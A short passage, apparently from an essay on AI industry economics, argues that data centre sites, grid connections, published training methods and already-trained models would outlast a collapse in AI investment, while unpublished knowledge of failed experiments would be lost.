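A data centre's building, substation and grid connection can outlast several generations of chips. Where a new grid connection takes years to obtain, a company that bought a failed data centre could start operating sooner than one that had to apply for its own connection.

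Training methods don't wear out, and many are public in papers and code. Developers can also keep running models they have already trained, at a cost that falls as chips improve. Firms could therefore go on learning to use the models of 2026 even if nobody could afford to train much better ones. Some knowledge would be lost when research teams broke up, because much of it concerns failed experiments that nobody published.
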